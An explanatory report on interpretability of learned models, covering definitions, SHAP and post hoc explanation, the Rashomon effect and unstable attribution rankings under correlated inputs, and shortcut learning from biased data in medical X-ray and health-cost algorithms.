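# Interpretability of learned models and design options for transparency

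## What it means to inspect a learned model

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can work out from a model itself why it gives a particular output. Credit scoring systems, tumour detectors and chatbots use learned models, which are functions whose parameters a computer sets by fitting data. The programmer who wrote a conventional program by hand can usually say what each line is for, but nobody chose each parameter of a learned model for a purpose. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have therefore looked for ways to read such models, explain them from outside, or build them to be readable.

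### How fitting works

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function f that turns an input x into a prediction, given parameters θ. Newton's law of gravity and a large neural network both meet this definition, and in the paper's view they differ in size and form but not in kind.

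Take a lender who wants to predict which borrowers will default. The lender has records of n past loans. Each record i holds some inputs xᵢ (income, debts, missed payments) and a known outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. The parameters start at arbitrary values, so the first predictions are poor. A loss function ℓ measures how poor, for instance by squaring the gap between prediction and outcome, and the overall loss is the average over the examples:

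L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Training lowers the loss L by gradient descent. For each parameter, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower L. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many times.

The formula contains only predictions and outcomes, so the loss does not depend on whether anyone can follow how f produces its predictions. Two settings of θ that predict equally well have the same loss, even if one amounts to a rule that a loan officer could recite and the other is too tangled to follow. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the difficulty of explaining language models to this omission. They argue that because the usual objective does not require internal values that split into meaningful units, there is no reason to expect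 any. They have a stake in this diagnosis because they work at Guide Labs, which trains language models with interpretability built in, but the omission itself is plain from the formula. Designers who want a readable model have to build in that requirement themselves, by adding a term to L, restricting which functions f may be, or changing the data.

### Inside a neural network

Most models that people find hard to interpret are neural networks, which are built from neurons. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines a neuron as a function that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. A common activation function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

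Neurons come in layers. Those in the first layer take the model's inputs, those in the next layer take the numbers that the first layer put out, and so on. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and the numbers they produce for a particular input are activations. At the end the network computes a score from the last hidden activations h₁, …, hₖ:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ + b

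The weights and biases of all the layers together make up the parameters θ. Even a toy network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 neurons each and a single output has 7,651 of them.

The final step is easy to read because each hidden value contributes its weight times its activation. It is harder to know what a hidden value such as h₁ represents. The network computes h₁ by applying an activation function to a weighted sum of earlier values, which it computed from the inputs in the same way, and nothing in training required the result to match a concept with a name. Without the activation functions, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum of the inputs, which would be much easier to read but could express far fewer relationships.

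*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as taking in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and producing a score for every token in its vocabulary. Each score is a weighted sum of the last hidden values, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The training examples are positions in the training text, and the loss is the average, over those positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

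### Three things people want to know

People who ask to see inside a model may want different things. A bank's risk officer deciding whether to adopt a credit model wants to know how the whole model works across all the applicants it might be used to assess. A refused applicant wants to know why the model gave one particular output. A legislator may care more about the data and choices that produced the model, such as why the lender chose to predict default, whose loans were in the records, and how the model was tested.

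Answering one of these questions seldom answers another. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, illustrate this with counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change would have altered the decision ("with a higher income you would have got the loan"). Such an explanation assumes that income should count. It also cannot show whether the lender's mistakes fall more heavily on one group, because that pattern appears only over many decisions. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò instead call for publishing the system's goal, how its designers made that goal measurable, and the tests and data behind the claim that it works. A lender could publish all of this about a model that nobody can read, or publish a fully readable model without disclosing where the records came from.

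### Terms, and how loosely people use them

In this report, interpretability concerns the model itself. Transparency is the broader aim of letting people inspect a system's workings, data and design choices, so it also covers the legislator's question.

An attribution is a number that measures how much an input, a training example, or a concept contributed to a model's output. A concept here is a variable inside the model that is tied to a description a person understands. The simplest way to calculate an input's attribution is to subtract the model's score without the input from its score with the input.

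An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, so that it predicts the effect of changes. Madsen and colleagues test this by using the attributions to forecast how far a change to the model's inputs or internal values will move its score, then making the change and measuring how far the score moves. The forecast and the measurement must agree to within a stated tolerance. The test also requires the change to be of a kind that occurred in training, because otherwise the measurement only shows how the model behaves on input unlike its training data.

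In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it describes what the model did, from its plausibility, or how convincing it is to people. They imagine a text classifier with a highlighter that marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with the highlighter than without it, because highlighted punctuation reliably signals an error, but every highlight would be false as an account of what the classifier did. Their worst case is a judge who mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending score for the real reason behind it. They also think strict faithfulness is unachievable for most models and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which inputs and on which tasks.

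These definitions are choices, and the literature does not agree on them. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, collected differing definitions from over a dozen works. Berente and colleagues treat interpretability as relative to the person looking at the model, and use "transparency" for the owner's willingness to disclose. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model transparent if it is understandable by itself, which is close to what others mean by interpretable. Definitions of "explainability" also differ. For Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability concerns a model's structure and explainability its fit with scientific knowledge, whereas *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) uses "interpretability" for insight into the data and "explainability" for insight into the model. Anyone comparing two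 papers therefore has to check first that they are about the same property.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) gives the best-known account of why "interpretability" has no settled meaning. It groups the several ideas the word covers into transparency, or how the model works, and post hoc explanation, or what else one can learn from the model once it exists. Transparency in this narrower sense can apply to the whole model, if a person could take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It can apply to the parts, if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It can also apply to the training procedure, if one can prove, for example, that it always arrives at the same solution.

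A model can be interpretable in one sense but not in another, and Lipton used this to dispute the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Fitting a linear model is well understood, but a linear model with thousands of inputs is too big for anyone to step through, and one with heavily engineered inputs has weights without an obvious meaning. A compact neural network might be easier to follow than a very deep decision tree. Lipton advised that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense and then show that it is.

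Lipton also asked why people want interpretability, given that a standard score requires only a model's predictions and the correct answers. The demand suggests that the score leaves out something they care about, such as fairness, safety, or how the model will behave when conditions change. This seems right, and it means there is no general standard for "interpretable enough", because it depends on what the score leaves out.

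### Explaining afterwards, or building to be read

A post hoc explanation comes from applying a method to a finished model that was not trained to support that method. A model is interpretable by design if its makers built or trained it so that people can read specified parts of its computation directly.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the standard example of a post hoc method, which divides a single prediction among the inputs. If the lender's model gives an average default risk of 10% and gives one applicant 30%, SHAP has 20 points to divide. It does this by revealing the applicant's details one at a time and measuring how the expected prediction changes. If missed payments come first, they might raise it from 10% to 25%, and income then raises it to 30%, for credits of 15 and 5 points. If income comes first, it might raise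 the prediction only to 12%, and missed payments add the other 18 points. SHAP averages over the orders, which gives 16.5 points to missed payments and 3.5 to income. With many inputs there are too many orders to try, so software usually estimates the average. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive scheme meets three conditions at once: the credits plus the average equal the prediction, a missing input gets no credit, and an input never loses credit when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or larger. Most models cannot run with inputs left blank, so the software has to fill in the details not yet revealed, and it commonly does so as if the inputs were independent.

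Much of SHAP's appeal is that it works on any model, and using it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018; final version 2019) argued against relying on such explanations for decisions about parole or medical treatment. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. It cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be identical to the original, which would no longer be needed. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the user does not know which.

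A simple model may closely match another model's outputs and still mislead about how that model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an imitation can use race to reproduce scores that the original computed without it. Whether COMPAS depends on race remained unknown because its formula is secret. Rudin also worried about data entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, over half of the forms will contain an error, and nobody who later uses the score is well placed to notice it. Rudin concluded that high-stakes decisions should use models that need no separate explanation,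 and disputed that such models must be less accurate.

The COMPAS example is strong and does not depend on the rest of the case, but the remedy is more open to dispute. Jacovi and Goldberg answered that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. They pointed to attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that show how much it draws on each word. Researchers had taken these weights for built-in explanations, but later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. *No silver bullet* objects that a rule requiring interpretable models is hard to apply because nobody has rigorously defined them. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports that Watson and colleagues reject the rule for medicine, holding that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin would reply that doctors seldom have to choose between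 interpretability and better results, though how often they do has to be measured.

Reviews now tend to classify a method as intrinsic or not by where its readable parts sit. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls a method intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. A model that adds up a separate effect for each input meets this definition, since editing the term for income, for example, changes the score. SHAP does not, because its numbers can be altered or deleted without affecting the prediction. Some recent designs send part of the information through readable components and the rest through an unlabelled side channel to maintain performance. Gao and colleagues count these as intrinsic but only partly faithful to the model's structure.

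Being on the path of computation cannot be enough to make a part interpretable, since every weight in an ordinary network is on it too. Madsen and colleagues are more exact about what "interpretable" means. Besides a place in the computation and the two conditions for faithfulness, they require that each part's description be accurate and that the described parts account for a stated share of the prediction, with the remainder reported. A variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender would meet the conditions on place and faithfulness but fail on its description. Turning it up or down would have the effect that the attribution predicted, but a reader would still be wrong about what the variable represented. Even a model that meets every condition is interpretable only for the questions its makers built it to answer, and the rest of its neurons may be as obscure as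 those in any other model.

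## How correlated inputs lead equally accurate models to different reasons

A faithful explanation describes how one model works. A second model trained on the same data may be just as accurate but work differently, especially when inputs are correlated.

Suppose a dataset has two inputs that are always equal and a target that is twice their value. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, fits this data perfectly whenever its weights add up to 2. When both inputs are 3, models with weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) therefore all predict 6. Setting each input to zero in turn and measuring how far the prediction falls gives attributions of 6 and 0 for the first model, 3 and 3 for the second, and 0 and 6 for the third. With weights (5, −3), the attributions are 15 and −9, so the second input appears to push the prediction down.

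More data of the same kind would not settle which reasons are right, because every new record would fit all of these models. Each pair of attributions correctly describes its own model. The models all make the same predictions while the two inputs stay equal. But if only the second input drops to 1, the predictions become 6, 4 and 2, and the model with weights (5, −3) predicts 12.

Real inputs are often collinear, meaning so strongly correlated that one can largely replace another, though they are seldom identical. Suppose two inputs have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the best weights are (1, 1). Moving an amount δ of weight from one input to the other adds 2δ²(1 − ρ) to the average squared error. Moving all the weight onto one input (δ = 1) therefore adds 2 if the inputs are uncorrelated, but only 0.04 if ρ is 0.98, an increase that a little noise in the target can easily hide.

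### The set of nearly best models

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same incident. Choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear regression means choosing among about 140,000 equations. Many of them usually have errors within 1% of the lowest, and they can use entirely different variables. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He used the effect to argue against statisticians' habit of assuming that a model that fits well is the one that generated the data. As Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, a good fit can't show which model generated the data if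 many different models fit equally well.

The Rashomon set makes the idea exact. For a class of models F and a tolerance ε, it is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where L is the expected loss on new cases and f* is the best model in the class, or some other reference model. In the example above, with ε = 0, the set is the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. Nobody can compute the expected loss exactly, so researchers usually estimate it on held-out data. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, did this for models that predict a vehicle's actions from traffic scenes. With a 5% tolerance, all 100 of their tree-based models qualified, but only 32 of 116 neural networks did. The size of a Rashomon set thus depends on the tolerance and the class of models, both of which the researcher picks.

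In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied how equally accurate models differ in behaviour, rather than in their explanations. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary details, such as the seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. One of their examples has the same structure as w₁ + w₂ = 2. Early in an epidemic, case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Many pairs of rates fit the early counts equally well but give forecasts of the peak that differ by orders of magnitude.

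D'Amour and colleagues also ran an experiment with real collinear inputs. Many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that analysts who build genetic risk scores sort them into clusters and keep one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear scores for pressure inside the eye, varying which variant represented each cluster, and fitted them to mostly British participants in the UK Biobank. The scores did about equally well on held-out British participants. Their performance varied far more on "non-British" participants, and a score's rank in the British data barely predicted its rank in this group (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would be perfect). The standard method of choosing variants was slightly better than random choice in the British data and no better outside it. Performance probably varied more outside the British data because variants that are strongly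 correlated in one population are less correlated in another, as when the second input drops to 1 in the worked example.

Image classifiers behaved similarly, although their correlated inputs are harder to list. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated copies.

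### A proof about rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of collinear inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They usually measure importance by the average size of an input's SHAP value over many cases. A ranking is faithful if it places one input above another whenever the first has the larger attribution in the model, stable if it stays the same for every retrained model, and complete if it orders every pair of inputs without ties. This kind of faithfulness is narrower than the ability to predict the effect of changes, because it takes the model's attributions as given.

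Suppose a lender's training procedure can produce one model in which income has the larger attribution and another in which the debt-to-income ratio does. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the second model. But the debt-to-income ratio has the larger attribution in that model, so a faithful ranking must put it first, which is a contradiction. Ranking the debt-to-income ratio first leads to the same contradiction in the first model. Caraker and colleagues proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

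The argument depends almost entirely on its premise that retraining can reverse the order. Caraker and colleagues support this premise with an argument from symmetry. If swapping two inputs leaves the statistics of the data unchanged, then swapping their roles inside any good model produces an equally accurate model with the two attributions reversed. This step doesn't require correlation, since two unrelated inputs that mattered exactly equally could also be swapped. But correlation allows nearly optimal models to differ greatly, so a swap can reverse a large gap between the attributions and not just a trivial one.

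Conversely, two strongly correlated inputs can keep a stable order if one of them clearly matters more. Let Δ be the average gap between their attributions over many retrained models, and σ the standard deviation of that gap. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the share of models that reverse the usual order is

flip rate = Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The rate is 50% when Δ is zero, 16% when Δ equals σ, and about 2% when Δ is twice σ. Caraker and colleagues compared this formula with 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. It was accurate where Δ was at least half of σ, but too pessimistic below that, predicting a rate of 40% where they observed 18%.

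In a standard dataset of breast tumour measurements, a perimeter measure and an area measure with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance had a flip rate of 48%. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, had a flip rate of 2%. The paper's abstract describes ranking collinear pairs as a coin flip, but this is true only of pairs with about equal importance.

### Why boosting exaggerates the gap

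Gradient boosting, a common method for data in tables, builds decision trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier trees left. A decision tree sorts cases by splits, which are yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether income is above some amount.

Suppose income and the debt ratio matter equally, and the first tree happens to split on income. That split removes the error that income can explain, including the part that the debt ratio could have explained just as well. The debt ratio is left with only the share of its variance that income does not predict, which is 1 − ρ². From this, Caraker and colleagues estimate that over T trees income gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and the debt ratio gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). If attributions are proportional to the number of splits, then

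attribution of income / attribution of debt ratio = 1/(1 − ρ²)

This is about 2.8 at ρ = 0.8 and 5.3 at ρ = 0.9, even though the two inputs matter equally.

The ratios that Caraker and colleagues measured in simulated data were much smaller at high correlations:

| Ratio of splits | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
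| Trees with one split | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

Caraker and colleagues correct their formula to account for a single split only sorting an input into two groups, which captures at most 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed input. The corrected ratio is 1/(1 − αρ²), with α around 0.64 for one-split trees. At ρ = 0.9 it predicts 2.1, close to the measured 1.99. It works less well for larger trees. At depth 3 the ratio hardly depends on the correlation, because each tree uses several inputs. At depth 10 it is already above 2 when ρ is only 0.3, so most of the gap there must have another cause. Caraker and colleagues call their formulas order-of-magnitude predictions, but the uncorrected one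 seems less accurate than that. The impossibility theorem does not depend on any of these formulas.

Separate evidence suggests that the sequence of trees is part of the cause. A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), compared attributions averaged over many separately trained models with those from one long boosted model that had the same total number of trees. The long model's attributions were the least reproducible of any method tested.

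Random forests also combine many trees, but each tree trains independently on its own random sample of the data, so no tree corrects another's errors. Two interchangeable inputs then each get about half the splits. A typical result might be 55 to 45 out of 100 splits, a ratio of 1.2, or 5,050 to 4,950 out of 10,000, a ratio of 1.02. The ratio approaches 1 as the forest grows, although either input may still get slightly more splits. Caraker and colleagues derived this limit but did not test it.

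They have no general formula for neural networks, but they found greater instability in them. On the tumour data, 87% of input pairs had flip rates above 10% across 20 networks, compared with 37% for boosted trees. Estimating SHAP values also adds noise, so they recomputed the values 20 times for a single network. Only 11% of pairs then had flip rates above 10%, so differences between the networks were the main cause.

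### How often rankings flip

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 boosted models on each, changing only the seed, and looked at every pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5. A dataset counted as unstable if any such pair had a flip rate above 10%, which means at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the rest. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% among those with 20 or more.

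Twenty models are too few to measure a flip rate near the threshold. A pair with a true rate of 10% has only a 32% chance of crossing the threshold in the survey. (The paper also gives this figure as 60%, but its table shows that 60% applies to a true rate of 15%.) Caraker and colleagues conclude that 68% is a lower bound, which does not follow, because chance can also push a fairly stable pair over the threshold, and a dataset needs only one such pair to be counted. A pair with a true rate of 5% crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time. In a dataset with 50 such pairs, the probability that at least one crosses would be 98% if the pairs were independent. This may also explain some of the difference between small and large datasets. The survey shows that reversals are common in benchmark data, but 68% is not the share of unreliable rankings.

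The seed matters only if training involves randomness. XGBoost, the boosting program in the survey, produces the same model every time if each tree can use all the rows and all the inputs. A lender could make its ranking reproducible that way, but only until the data changed. When Caraker and colleagues kept the seed fixed and varied which rows the model trained on, 45 pairs were unstable, compared with 67 when they varied XGBoost's internal randomness.

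### Reasons for refusing a loan

US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model in which income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of about 0.85 in absolute value. The lender cites insufficient income when the model is trained with one random seed and excessive debt when it is trained with another, even though the applicant, the data and the method are the same.

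The paper's tests support this example only in part. In synthetic credit data, where the two inputs had a correlation of 0.99, their order of importance flipped 8% of the time, far less than the "roughly half" suggested in the paper's introduction. On 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs flipped, because in each pair one input mattered clearly more than the other.

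In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, the model's inputs included five correlated kinds of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime. The model refused 6,602 applicants, and for 43% of them the main reason depended on which of 25 retrained models the lender used. Reasons for one person can be less stable than an overall ranking of inputs, which averages over many cases. But the most frequent swap was between salary and bonus, and a lender could sensibly report both as income.

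Advice based on unstable reasons is also unreliable. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a change recommended based on one model may not change the decision of another, equally valid model. For example, a loan applicant may spend a year paying off debt, as the lender's explanation suggested, and then find that the lender has retrained the model and debt now counts for little.

### Averaging over retrained models

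Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy that gives up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different seeds, computes each input's importance in every model, and averages the results. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of models, M. To decide whether two inputs are tied, the researchers divide the average gap between their importances by its standard error, σ/√M, and treat a result below 1.96 as no reliable difference. The lender would then report income and debt jointly as the main reasons.

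In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. Resampling the SHAP values of a single model did not reduce it, because the disagreement is between models. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* reports that averaging raised a measure of stability from 0.339 to 0.925 on the tumour data, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 on California house-price data, where stability was already high.

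Close pairs need many more models. For the perimeter and area measurements, the flip rate was 45% with one model, 45% with ten and 30% with 25. It then fell to zero with 50, but Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models, so there was probably just one average of 50 to take and nothing for it to disagree with. Their formula for the number of models that brings the flip rate down to 5% is

M = 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

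and for this pair it gives about 120.

More basically, the average describes a family of models, while a lender uses one. In the worked example, averaging the attributions of the three models gives 3 for each input. If the lender has deployed the model with weights (2, 0), that average is stable but wrong about that model, which ignores the second input. Caraker and colleagues accept that their theorem concerns the whole Rashomon set, and that someone debugging a deployed model should look at that model's own values, with a warning about their instability.

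They are less careful about audits for discrimination, arguing that if postcode, a possible proxy for race, is collinear with income, an audit's finding depends on the random seed and not on the model's actual reliance on postcode. But the seed can change that reliance. A model that relies on postcode will treat people differently from one that relies on income when the two diverge, and an auditor who reports this about the deployed model is right, even if a model trained with another seed would pass. Averaging across seeds would hide the difference. It suits a researcher who wants to know which inputs matter in general, but not an applicant or regulator asking about the model that made a decision.

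One way to close the gap is to deploy the average of the models' predictions as well. Breiman reported that averaging many small regressions for identifying toxic chemicals was more accurate and more stable than using one. The explanation can then describe the model in use, but this requires running many models. A lender could also drop or combine correlated inputs, which changes the model too.

The average also depends on which models go into it. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast the volatility of US shares from the strongly correlated values of the previous 100 days, using different optimizers, the rules that turn the loss into parameter changes. In 11 of 12 comparisons, networks trained with different optimizers from the same starting weights and data order differed more than repeated runs of either optimizer. Their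 typical errors were nearly identical, yet in one type of network, those trained with the Adam optimizer relied more on recent days, and those trained with the Muon optimizer relied more on the middle of the period. Averaging over seeds with one optimizer would give a stable answer that another optimizer might not reproduce.

### Whether explanations can tell the models apart

If one model will make the decisions, people need explanations that show how it differs from other equally accurate models. Several 2026 studies examine whether existing methods provide them. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) links the type of model to disagreement between the explanations of models that make the same predictions. For image classifiers, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that varying the random starting weights produced fewer nearly best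 models than varying other sources of randomness, but these models' explanations often agreed less, so a small Rashomon set (the set of nearly best models) does not guarantee similar explanations.

Different attributions do not always mean that models behave differently. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models on house prices and 85 on wine quality, and kept those with errors within 15% of the best. When SHAP ranked different inputs highest for two models, they changed those inputs and checked whether each model responded more strongly to its own top input. This check failed in 76% of such cases for houses and 66% for wine, roughly what random attributions would give. The top inputs differed in only 10 to 12% of comparisons, so the result provides little evidence about cases where SHAP ranked the same input highest. LIME, which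 fits a simple linear model around a single case, almost always ranked the same input highest across models. One input may have dominated, or LIME may obscure differences between models, but the results could not show which.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that common ways of scoring explanations hide such differences. Some scores check only whether an explanation ranks the inputs in the right order of importance. An explanation that ranks the first input higher then gets the same score for a model with weights 0.7 and 0.3 as for one with weights 0.5 and 0.3, although the first model relies on that input more. Their alternative, AXE, looks up similar cases in the data to measure how well the inputs that an explanation names as most important recover the model's predictions on their own.

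SHAP and LIME run a model on artificial inputs, so a dishonest developer can build a model that discriminates when run on real applicants' data but not on artificial inputs. The explanation then leaves out the protected attribute. AXE was designed to resist this deception, and because it uses only real cases, it detected the manipulation every time in Rawal and colleagues' tests.

The same restriction limits what AXE can do about collinearity. In the worked example, either input alone recovers every prediction of the models with weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), so AXE would give the same score to an explanation naming the first input as to one naming the second. Changing one input while holding the other fixed would distinguish the models, but it would also create a case unlike any in the data, and a model can be built to mislead on such cases. Real cases in which the two inputs differ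 avoid both problems. If none exist, someone has to produce them by experiment, as with causal graphs that fit the data equally well.

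## How biased data teaches shortcuts that accuracy tests miss

Equally accurate models can rely on different patterns when their inputs are correlated, but biased data can lead all of them to rely on the same shortcut. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. Training doesn't separate shortcuts from sound patterns, because both lower the loss.

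### From data collection to shortcut

In selection bias, the way cases enter the dataset links an irrelevant input to the label. If a team takes most of its pneumonia X-rays from one hospital and most of its healthy ones from another, anything in an image that shows which hospital it came from also predicts whether it is labeled as pneumonia.

Label bias occurs when the recorded label measures something other than what users take the model's output to mean. For example, police records show arrests rather than crimes, so a model trained on them predicts arrests, including any that result from heavier policing of one district.

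In confounding, a hidden common cause affects both an input and the label. Hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, and these patients are more likely to have pneumonia. Traces of a portable machine in the image therefore predict pneumonia, although the machine does not cause it.

Developers usually test a model on records that they set aside at random before training. This test exposes a model that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split gives the test set the same mix of hospitals, flawed label and hidden causes as the training set. The test estimates the average loss over the distribution P that produced the records. Users need to know the average loss over another distribution, Q, where the hospitals or the treatment may differ, or where the true outcome replaces the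 recorded one. A larger test set makes the estimate for P more precise but provides no information about Q.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied selection bias with 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels were also looser because they counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

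The researchers trained a neural network on pooled images from Mount Sinai and NIH, putting all of each patient's images in either the training or the test data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The network's AUC was 0.931 on pooled test images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

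Within each hospital, the network did no better than one trained on that hospital alone. Its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, compared with 0.802 and 0.750 for the single-hospital networks. The pooled figure was higher because in about three-quarters of the pairs that AUC compares, the two patients came from different hospitals, and ranking them by hospital usually put them in the right order. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861, because about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the other cases. For such a rule, the AUC is (1 + 0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86.

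The lower figure for Indiana therefore doesn't mean that the network was worse at detecting pneumonia from the lungs there. It did better in Indiana than either single-hospital network (0.725 and 0.756), though Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the difference could be due to chance.

A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct for over 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image were a strong clue, but cropping them out would not have hidden the hospital from the network. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 regions per image were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

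This result proves that the images contained the information, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test that, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had a pneumonia rate of 5%, and the groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, pooled test set | AUC, Indiana |
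|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on the pooled test set when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, but it did no better in Indiana. Its results there may have got worse, although each of those figures is uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction. The gap closed when the diagnosis was equally common at each hospital. Rebalancing data, a method covered later, is based on this idea.

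The problem can also occur in data from a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish portable scans taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia was less common in the emergency department scans (32.8%) than in the inpatient ones (41.1%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images by hand.

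### Medical cost as a label for medical need

US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm was trained to predict a patient's total medical cost for a year from the previous year's insurance claims, excluding race. The health system treated this cost as a measure of medical need, and patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically.

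Sicker patients cost more on average, which makes cost seem a reasonable label. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

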